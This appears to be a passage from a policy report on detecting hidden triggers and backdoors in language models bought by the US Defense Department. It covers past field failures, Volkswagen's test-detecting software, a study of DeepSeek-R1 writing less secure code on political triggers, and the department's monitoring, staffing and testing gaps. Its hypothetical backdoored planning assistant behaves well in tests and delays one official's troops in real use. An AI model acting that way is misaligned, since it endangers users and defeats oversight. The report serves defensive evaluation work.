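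Michael's concern about poisoned training data was therefore reasonable as a general point, but it applies equally to the companies whose models replaced Anthropic's. According to an Axios report quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, the government treated those companies differently, saying in a filing about the risks of employing foreign workers that "technical and security assurances" from their leaders, together with their trustworthy behavior, reduced the risk. Those leaders could give assurances in good faith and still be wrong if an employee had poisoned the data without their knowledge.

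## Failures and hidden conditions seen in fielded systems

Suppliers and the department mostly test systems before they are in wide use. Several faults were found only afterwards, when a system encountered a condition its testers had not tried. The oldest of these cases involve conventional software, where engineers could find the cause by reading the code.

### The Patriot and the F-22

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

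The computer's clock stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted that number into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer's 24-bit registers cut the result slightly short. The error was about 95 billionths of a second per count, and it grew for as long as the system ran.

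| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift is the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed, about 2,000 meters per second by these figures. The radar searched for a missile only within a limited area, called the range gate, and lost it once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. Israeli data showed a 20 percent shift after 8 hours, or 2.5 percent an hour. At that rate a battery would lose a Scud after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

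The Army had designed the Patriot to move often, run for only a few hours in one place, and defend against aircraft flying at less than half a Scud's speed. Testers planning for that use would have had no reason to include a 100-hour run. Because the error grew steadily, a shorter test could still have exposed the fault if someone had measured the drift and projected it forward, but the planning assistant gives no such early sign.

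The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and the data showing the drift reached the Army on February 11, two weeks before the attack. The Army released corrected software on February 16, but it did not reach Dhahran until February 26.

Turning a Patriot battery off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so crews could have avoided the problem without new software. But Army officials assumed that nobody except the Israelis ran one for eight hours or more, and they did not use the Israeli data to work out the limit on run time. On February 21 they warned about "very long run times" but gave no number.

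The F-22 fighter had a similar problem with an untested condition. In February 2007, twelve F-22s flying from Hawaii to Japan on the type's first overseas deployment had to turn back. Retired Major General Don Shepperd told CNN that they had lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications at the International Date Line (transcript in Defense Industry Daily, *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*, 2007). The pilots could not reset the systems and followed their tankers back to Hawaii. Shepperd thought they could have been in serious trouble in bad weather or without the tankers.

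The exact cause is uncertain. Time reported that nothing in the aircraft's 1.7 million lines of code covered crossing the date line. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* instead blamed the change from west to east longitude there. FlightGlobal reported that the Air Force confirmed a navigation software problem but would not discuss the date line.

The Air Force also did not explain why testing had missed the fault. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007) reports that the squadron flew from Virginia and had most recently deployed to Alaska. Its aircraft had probably never needed to cross the International Date Line. Testers could easily have simulated the crossing, since a map has only a few places where a coordinate or date jumps, and they can list them all.

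Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had a correction ready within 48 hours. All twelve aircraft had failed on the same route, which was a strong clue, and engineers could then look for the code that handled position and date. In the Patriot case, GAO checked the Army's explanation by examining the machine instructions responsible and checked the correction by repeating the key calculations. No one can yet check a correction to a language model this way.

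### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently under a hidden condition, but engineers had put it there to deceive the testers. They couldn't build a diesel engine that met American limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they used software that recognized the official emissions test and turned up the emissions controls during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

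Regulators test a car's emissions on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out from the engine computer's code how the software used this schedule to detect a test. At the start, it checked that temperatures and air pressure were in a set range. It then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. Later versions stored up to seven pairs of distance-time curves, many of which closely matched official tests. The car stayed in its clean mode until its distance had strayed outside every pair at least once. In 2014, the engineers added a check on the angle of the steering wheel.

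The emissions software treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. It might therefore run clean on a real road by mistake, but it almost never ran dirty in a test, where the cheating could be caught. A saboteur designing a model to recognize tests would have the same reason to prefer that it mistake real use for a test.

A hidden condition can be even simpler, such as how long a system has been running. Contag and colleagues found that a Fiat 500X cut back one of its emission controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, by which time a typical test would be over. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test. Running time was also the hidden condition in the Patriot. The department's testers could check for a similar condition in a language model by continuing some conversations for as long as real users do.

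Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, notes that neither Volkswagen's required tests of cars already in use nor the Environmental Protection Agency's own laboratory tests revealed an emissions problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring emissions on the road in a study for an independent transport research group, and their center published the results in March 2014. A BMW diesel in the same study met its targets, so the standard was achievable.

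The cause of the discrepancy was not immediately clear, and Volkswagen employees gave regulators false technical explanations for more than 18 months. They also described a software update as improving durability and emissions, although it helped the cars detect tests. The company's later settlement requires it to test cars on the road with portable equipment.

The part of this lesson that applies to language models is comparing tests with ordinary use, which could expose a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The comparison exposed Volkswagen quickly because the trigger was the absence of a test, and nearly every drive meets that condition. But if the planning assistant delayed the official's troops only outside tests, a sample of real requests would reveal the delay only if it included a request to move that official's troops.

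A model's behavior is also harder to measure than a vehicle's emissions. Testers can compare an exhaust reading with a legal limit, but no instrument measures whether a briefing left out an important fact.

The code analysis that worked on Volkswagen's software also doesn't transfer easily to other systems. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that found potential cheating software in 406 of 926 versions of engine code. They knew what to search for because they had already studied the Volkswagen software by hand, using technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. Their program looked for pairs of curves, so it would have missed Fiat's timer.

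### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

Language models in public use can also have hidden conditions. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025, wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned certain subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, prepared 50 programming tasks and a standing instruction that the model was a helpful assistant that generates code. It then added phrases unrelated to the tasks to the instruction, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each model in the study received 30,250 requests, covering every combination of 121 versions of the instruction and 50 tasks five times. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

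Another language model rated the security of each answer. CrowdStrike compared the model's ratings with a person's ratings of 85 answers and found that the model correctly identified vulnerable code 91 percent of the time.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when the instruction had no added phrase, and in 27.2 percent when the instruction said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is about 43 percent, or 8.2 percentage points. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

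DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted such requests. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes planned the whole answer in its written reasoning before refusing. Users would readily notice the refusals but not the insecure code.

The overall pattern in these results is more persuasive than any single figure. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable answers. With 121 versions, about six would differ from the baseline by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, and CrowdStrike reports no correction for this. Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because the phrases CrowdStrike highlights concern related political subjects. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly, but it was trained on the larger model's answers, so it is not independent evidence.

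CrowdStrike gives baseline rates for two Western models but not their rates with the same political phrases, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to DeepSeek. The model that rated the code may also have judged it more harshly when it mentioned a sensitive subject.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad qualities. That association could then have spread to unrelated work, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

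Alternatively, the model may have learned from poorly built websites that happened to mention these groups, but a follow-up experiment gives some reason to doubt this. CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community and, for comparison, a website for a football fan club, since that site might also be an amateur project. The Uyghur site had severe flaws every time. In one version, anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. The football sites had less serious flaws, but CrowdStrike does not say how many of each it examined.

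Either explanation would make this an accidental quirk, but it would expose users to attack as surely as a backdoor would. An individual programmer would also find it very hard to notice. The model wrote vulnerable code for about one request in five even without the trigger, so a programmer who found a flaw in a program for a Tibetan client could not tell whether the client's location had caused it. Under standard statistical assumptions, a tester would need about 400 answers with the trigger and 400 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent.

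CrowdStrike found the effect because it could guess which subjects to try. The department cannot buy DeepSeek's models, but it could use the same method on the ones it does buy, replacing the political phrases with the names of officials, allies and military units. The set of 30,250 requests is small enough for an automated test. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough.

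US government evaluations of Chinese models have mostly not tested whether political subjects affect the security of the code the models write. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models, including R1. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Agents built on the most secure of the three were 12 times more likely than American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. These findings support concern about DeepSeek's models, but CAISI's summary reports no test of how political subjects affect code security.

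CAISI's (2026) evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, focused on ability and cost. The model solved 74 percent of the tasks in one programming benchmark. A model could score this well and still show the behavior CrowdStrike described, because ordinary programming tasks would not normally mention Tibet.

Chinese models also differ from one another. CAISI found that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 may resist planted instructions better than other open Chinese models it had tested. Testers can use a supplier's country to help choose which subjects to try, but they still have to examine each model.

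### Monitoring as a form of testing

Monitoring a model after release tests it on real requests, so nobody has to think of the official's name or decide which routes to fly. But a fault may harm users before anyone finds it.

Monitoring the planning assistant would require a log of each full request, any attached documents, the answer, the time and the exact model version. If an officer then reported one late plan, investigators could search for every other plan involving the same official. They could also send the original request to the same version again, with and without the official's name. Without a log, they would have only the officer's recollection of an answer that the model might not repeat. The logs would contain sensitive military plans, so the department would have to restrict access to them.

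A log also lets testers compare groups of requests, as CrowdStrike did. Suppose users across the department ask for 10,000 movement plans a day. Another supplier's model drafts the same plans, and a program flags each pair whose arrival dates differ by at least a day. If 2 percent of pairs differ for harmless reasons, the program will raise about 200 flags a day, too many for people to investigate one by one.

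Over 30 days, the program would flag about 6,000 of 300,000 plans. If the assistant's trigger arose in one request per 10,000 and always caused a delay, about 30 of those flags would be genuine. Sorting the results by official would make them stand out, because the program would have flagged every plan involving this official's troops but only about 2 percent of the others. This would work only if the second model didn't have the same fault and someone thought to sort by official. If the trigger arose in only one request per million, it would appear about once every 100 days, and the pattern could take years to emerge.

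Even a clear pattern helps only if someone acts on it quickly. The Army had the Israeli data for two weeks, but its warning was too vague for crews to know when to restart their batteries. A warning that the planning assistant "may sometimes produce late plans" would be similarly unhelpful. Telling officers to recalculate the arrival date whenever a request names a senior official would protect them while the supplier worked on a fix.

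Monitoring offers much less protection against a saboteur who chooses a trigger that will appear only in a crisis. If the trigger is a phrase first used in the orders for a war, months of peacetime logs will contain no example of it, and the first late plan might be the most important one.

### Runtime assurance

A safeguard that acts immediately could limit the damage from a trigger nobody has found. The Department of Defense describes one such design, *runtime assurance*, in its guidebook on developmental testing. A machine-learning model runs alongside a simpler system that performs less well but is more dependable. A decision module continuously checks the situation and selects which system to use.

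For example, a machine-learning model might drive a supply truck at 15 meters per second. If the brakes slow the truck by 5 meters per second every second, it needs 15² ÷ (2 × 5), or 22.5 meters, to stop. The decision module could hand control to a simple braking program whenever an obstacle came within 30 meters. Because the module checks the distance to the obstacle, the design can protect against a failure to brake caused by bad weather, an accidental quirk or a backdoor, even if nobody knows what triggers it.

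Adding a simpler backup system also creates more to test. Testers have to confirm that the decision module recognizes danger in time, that control passes smoothly in both directions, and that the backup can do the job when it takes over. The combination may have faults that neither system has alone, and the cause of a failure can be harder to find.

The planning assistant has nothing comparable to a distance to an obstacle. The guidebook suggests that a decision module could check whether the system is in an unfamiliar state, or whether the input or output falls outside the range seen during training. For the assistant, the answer to each would probably be no, because the request is ordinary and the late plan looks like many other plans.

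A more promising suggestion in the guidebook is for the decision module to check whether a very small change in the input would greatly change the output. For each movement request, a program could replace people's names with neutral labels, resubmit the request to the assistant and compare the arrival dates. This would expose the delay even if no one knew which official was involved. It would at least double the number of requests, and some plans would change for good reasons, such as an official's security needs. It would also fail if the assistant could identify the official from a job title or other details left in the request.

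The department could also use a simple, trusted program to check the measurable parts of the assistant's plans. For example, an ordinary scheduling program could calculate the earliest possible arrival from the route, the number of rail cars and the loading time. If the assistant's date were much later, the program could show both dates and require an officer to choose. This would not help with a secret loyalty that slants a budget summary, because no simple program can calculate what a fair summary should contain.

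For that kind of work, the dependable alternative is usually a person. The guidebook tells testers to check whether a human who takes over has problems with attention, fatigue, response time or bias. An officer reviewing a briefing has more time than someone taking the wheel of a truck, but must know the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

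## Staff, authority and time: what audits of the test offices show

In nearly every way of finding a hidden trigger, the last step is for a person to judge whether a plan looks wrong. Someone also has to persuade the supplier to give testers access. GAO has recently reviewed two offices that would do much of this work. Its June 2026 review covers the operational test office, which lost most of its civilian staff in 2025. Its October 2026 review covers the responsible use of AI, which CDAO oversees. Neither review was about hidden behavior in language models, but both help show how many people are available and what they can require of others.

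### The cut to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The office had seven days to end its contract support and notify the civilians who would lose their jobs. After 60 days it could request contractors again, subject to review by the deputy secretary. Hegseth estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

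GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorized civilian posts before and after the order. The totals here are sums of GAO's figures.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
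| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press reports give other figures for the office's earlier size because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 94 staff, made up of 82 civilians and 12 military members. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports 126 civilian posts, 20 of them vacant. That figure also comes from GAO, but GAO's own table has only 89 posts for the same month, perhaps because it leaves out units that the office closed or returned to the military services. Depending on the starting figure, the order removed between 63 and 76 percent of the civilians or civilian posts.

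Military Times reported in July 2026 that the office had closed two of its directorates. One handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which would normally include AI, so its closure may have slowed the revision of the manual that leaves out generative AI. But the cuts can't explain why the manual left it out, because the office issued the manual five months before Hegseth's order.

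The loss of contractors may matter as much for AI testing as the loss of civil servants. The order removed 100 to 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Many worked for research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that also manages the department's raw test data. GAO found that the office had trouble getting test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

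### Fewer programs, but more work for each person

The oversight list had between 237 and 266 programs in each fiscal year from 2021 through 2024. In fiscal 2025 it fell from 265 to 173. Some programs left the list because their testing was complete or the department had canceled or merged them, and others because the office decided oversight was no longer necessary. The cuts therefore removed less oversight than the drop of 92 programs suggests.

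The number of posts fell faster than the number of programs. In May 2025, the air, naval, space and land areas together had 62 posts, or about one for every four programs on the previous year's list. In January 2026 they had 28, or about one for every six programs on the shorter list. This comparison is rough because programs differ in size and some posts may have been vacant. But the office's action officers, who assess individual programs, likewise told GAO that they had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know. They said this increased the risk that systems would reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify a system in which that had happened.

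A lack of expertise may be a bigger problem than a long list of programs when the system being tested is a language model. An action officer who knows radar could check that a team testing the planning assistant had followed its test plan, but might not think to ask whether the test requests used the names of real officials.

Many newer programs never get on the list. The department increasingly uses the *middle tier of acquisition*, a faster way to buy that skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the operational test office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its list. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing.

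### The argument over the cuts

The department argues that the office had grown beyond its legal purpose and was slowing the delivery of weapons. In its announcement, it said the order would remove redundancy and give the services "greater trust" to equip their forces. The services already do most of the hands-on testing, so a second review can add delay without finding anything new. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who considers the office valuable, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was also "burdensome" and that some reduction might make sense. In a speech in November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the department would accept more faulty purchases to get equipment to troops sooner.

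Critics reply that a military service that wants a new system has a reason to test it gently. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly, because it can report their shortcomings to Congress. He doubted that the Air Force's own test center had enough influence to get problems fixed. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, predicted that the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission.

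Zacharias also said that the office did useful work the law doesn't mention, including outreach to find new testing technologies, which the services lack the staff to do. This point matters most for hidden triggers, because developing a way to test language models is closer to research than to the test oversight the law requires. An order to eliminate functions the law doesn't require puts that work at risk first.

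The department has published little evidence for its side. Congress told the office to report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but the office had not done so by May 2026. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth for the analysis behind the $300 million estimate. They also noted in their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

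By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also describes the removal. Those reports were the main way for outsiders to learn which systems the office had examined and what it found. Without them, people outside government will find it harder to tell whether the office has tested a language model.

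### The new director's plans

According to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*, Amy Henninger became the office's director on March 23, 2026, and has a doctorate in computer engineering with an emphasis on AI. Henninger has also trained with a National Security Agency team that imitates hackers. In an opening statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Henninger described setting up a research effort on adversarial AI, a field that includes ways of attacking AI systems.

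In *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, Henninger supported several measures that would help testers look for hidden behavior. Henninger wrote that the office should evaluate the training data and the process around it "as though it is part of the actual system itself". Henninger also called access to suppliers' proprietary algorithms "crucial" and wrote that contracts should let independent test teams examine commercial systems that support critical missions. Henninger considered suppliers' own tests useful but not independent.

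Henninger also acknowledged shortages of tools, expertise, staff and money for testing software, and a particular need for better ways to test AI. Current methods "can only scale with manpower", and the answer was to test more without adding people. Automation would allow this for some of the work, such as comparing arrival dates, but not for judging whether a delay was justified.

These answers were statements of intent made before confirmation. The department's test policies also had other gaps. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including that testers help shape a program's acquisition strategy. The department agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and disagreed with one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

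### Whether commercial models come under the office at all

By law, the director and staff are independent of the under secretary for research and engineering and of everyone responsible for buying systems. Henninger wrote that, if resources allow, the office must oversee operational testing of every system the department buys through its formal acquisition process, including business software. In practice, the office has concentrated on major programs and those of high interest to Congress.

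The office's authority covers information systems that the director designates, so the director could probably add GenAI.mil to the oversight list. It is unclear whether any director has done so. Even if the portal were on the list, the office would have no binding test procedure written for language models, and its oversight would consist of reviewing someone else's tests.

A headquarters might also build the planning assistant itself, by writing instructions for a model on the GenAI.mil portal and attaching its own documents. The assistant would then have no program manager, budget line or test plan for the office to review. The portal has more than 60,000 AI agents, so even a fully staffed office could examine only a small sample. It would make more sense to test each underlying model thoroughly, then separately test the few agents whose advice affects military operations.

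Congress has also asked for a lighter process. Kraus (2026) reports in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that a provision of the fiscal 2026 defense act creates an alternative test pathway for all new software programs to "enhance agility". A quicker process could suit models that change every few months if it relied on repeated automated tests, but it would make testing worse if it only meant fewer tests.

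### CDAO's staff and its place in the department

If the operational test office doesn't oversee a commercial model, more of the responsibility falls to CDAO. CDAO's chief reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025 and now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also oversees developmental testing. The move could help testers, because one official can now tell CDAO's AI specialists and the developmental testers to share people, tools and data.

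But Michael also promotes the department's use of AI. In June 2026 he said that GenAI.mil had grown from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in about six months (ChatAI, *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*). That was still less than half of the workforce, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. The same official is therefore responsible for how quickly people adopt these models and for some of the tests that might slow adoption.

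Michael also described loading documents into a model and having it draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. A model with a secret loyalty could leave an awkward fact out of such a report, and someone who spent five hours with the documents would be less likely to notice the omission than people who spent 200.

CDAO's Responsible AI Division ran the 2024 bias bounty. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed adoption by building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". The department authorized ten posts for this work in 2023, but only three were filled in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. Other CDAO staff also test AI, so these figures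 don't measure the department's whole capacity.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarizes the rest of GAO's findings. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department's components did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because CDAO was busy with its generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components said collaboration would have helped solve problems they ran into during that period. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

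GAO also surveyed ten components about one use of AI each. Seven respondents said someone would monitor the system's outputs continuously after release, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified any operational risks. An Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, information that white-box tests and data checks depend on.

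The survey can't support conclusions about the whole department. It covered ten of the 378 uses of AI the department later reported, and CDAO officials believed the true total was higher. GAO also collected the answers between June and August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened.

GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter for the council, setting out its duties and how often it meets, and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations. Filling all ten posts would help, but GAO did not call for the skills needed to search for hidden triggers, such as experience with probes or auditing agents.

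The department may not know how many people with those skills it has. GAO had asked CDAO to set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 makes speed the priority. He wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Kraus. A planning assistant that secretly delayed troops would be an extreme case of imperfect alignment. The strategy calls for officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and sets up a Barrier Removal Board to target, in his words, "anything that slows down the acceleration of AI capabilities".

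There is a reasonable argument for adopting AI quickly. If a rival's headquarters plans twice as fast, waiting for a perfectly reliable assistant could lead to more deaths than using one with a few flaws. No test can prove that a model has no rare trigger, so a commander who insisted on such proof would never use AI. For work that people can easily check and correct, such as drafting a routine memo, quick adoption is probably right.

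The strategy's claim that delay is the greater danger is weaker for a backdoor, because a saboteur can time the failure for a crisis, when officers have the least time to check the model's advice. The claim may still be correct for many uses, but no one could judge whether it holds for a particular model until testers had looked for hidden behavior.

Testing doesn't always have to delay adoption. The department could approve a model for routine work, keep testing it, and later approve it for planning troop movements. The main risk is that the Barrier Removal Board would treat the second approval as a barrier.

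The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it. A test for objectivity might compare a model's answers about different political figures, much as Lamerton and Roger did. If the department runs such comparisons, it could add requests about military tasks with little extra work.

### The assessments Congress has ordered

Congress has ordered a more formal process. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires a team from across the department to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The law sets these deadlines:

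- June 1, 2026: the secretary sets up the team, with CDAO's chief as its head.
- January 1, 2027: the secretary chooses organizations to lead on particular kinds of AI use.
- June 1, 2027: the team completes its framework for assessing models.
- January 1, 2028: the department completes assessments of all its major AI systems.

It is unclear whether the department set up the team on time. The law requires it to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of each step, but does not require a public announcement.

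The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers built a model. The law doesn't mention backdoors or hidden triggers, so the team will have to decide whether to test for them. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that Congress set no minimum standard of performance and left important terms undefined. This flexibility is useful in a field whose methods change quickly, but it would also allow a framework made up mostly of ordinary benchmarks.

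The law names many members of the team, including information officers, acquisition executives and the under secretary for research and engineering. It does not name the operational test office. The secretary can add members, and this office would be a good addition because it is independent of the officials who buy and promote the models.

A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 department users a year, supports military activities or other department functions such as personnel management, and is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily meets the first condition and would probably meet the other two.

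A planning assistant used by 200 officers at one headquarters would not count as a major system, even if it helped plan the movement of several brigades. An assessment of its underlying model might still find a backdoor in the weights, but would miss a problem in the instructions or documents that the headquarters had added. Basumallik and colleagues object more broadly to the threshold because some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A better rule would also cover any system whose advice could put troops in danger.

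The schedule is slow for a technology whose suppliers release new models several times a year. GenAI.mil went from one supplier's model to three in its first nine months. A model that passes an assessment in late 2027 may be out of use a few months later. The framework would be much more useful if it required the department to repeat the main tests after every update.

The law allows the team to accept assessments from other agencies, which can save time. CAISI already tests commercial models and could search them for hidden behavior once for the whole government. The department would still need its own tests with military requests, such as how to move a brigade, because a civilian agency is unlikely to include them.

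Other orders call for faster purchases. On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the department 120 days to revise its buying procedures so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. That deadline fell eight months before the assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how the department would coordinate the two.

The fiscal 2026 act also created a committee of senior officials to prepare for more advanced AI, including by developing a policy on how to evaluate it. The committee's report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, but the law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own.

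Congress was still negotiating the fiscal 2027 defense act in July 2026. The House and Senate drafts included provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department, wide use of AI agents, and competition among suppliers. Internal reports would complement the duties that the Banks-Gillibrand bill would place on suppliers. If three headquarters each reported one strange plan, investigators could notice a pattern that no single headquarters would have seen.

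### Tools and access

CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) provides open-source software for testing AI, mainly models that classify images or find objects in them. Testers can use it to measure, for example, how much worse a model performs when a picture is blurred or has been altered to deceive the model. These tools suit the supervised learning that the operational test manual covers, but they are much less useful for finding a trigger in a written request.

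The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The program aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions, focusing on autonomous ground and air vehicles. SABER could give the department people who know how to attack AI, and some of their skills would carry over to language models. But attacking a drone's vision system is a different task from finding out whether a supplier's model already contains a backdoor.

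The operational test office's Cyber Assessment Program may be able to help sooner. It had regained nine of its ten posts by January 2026, and Henninger said it supports special assessments of adversarial AI. Its staff already work with teams that imitate an enemy, so they are used to looking for weaknesses that someone has tried to hide.

The department's access to suppliers' models will depend on its contracts, but GAO found that its policies did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, including which contract terms on data rights and testing had worked. If one program office obtained activations or training records from a supplier, the office negotiating with the next supplier might never hear about it.

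The table compares what each method needs with what the public record shows about the department.

| Method | What it needs | What the department is publicly known to have |
|---|---|---|
| Trying a list of likely triggers | Ordinary access to the model, a good list and a program to check the answers | Access to the models on GenAI.mil, but no published results from such tests |
| Auditing agents | A well-founded suspicion, control over the start of the model's answer and people to review the reports | No public record of an audit for hidden loyalties |
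| Replaying real requests | Records of requests and attachments, with permission to use them | Almost 1.7 million users who produce such requests; unclear whether testers can see the records |
| Crowdsourced red-teaming | Varied participants, rewards for finding rare faults and people to judge the reports | Two public exercises in 2024 and a Responsible AI Division with seven of its ten posts vacant in February 2026 |
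| Probes and activation matching | Weights or activations, specialists and, for matching, a clean model | A manual that encourages access to weights but excludes language models; no public confirmation that suppliers have granted it |
| Trigger inversion and weight analysis | Weights, computing power and, for weight analysis, usually many labeled models | TrojAI's public software and models, which are far smaller than current commercial ones |
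| Screening training data | The data, and evidence that the supplier trained on nothing else | Guidance that calls for data checks; no public sign that a commercial supplier has handed over its data |
| Monitoring after release | Full logs, a way to recognize bad answers and staff who can act quickly | Plans for continuous monitoring in seven of the ten systems in GAO's survey |
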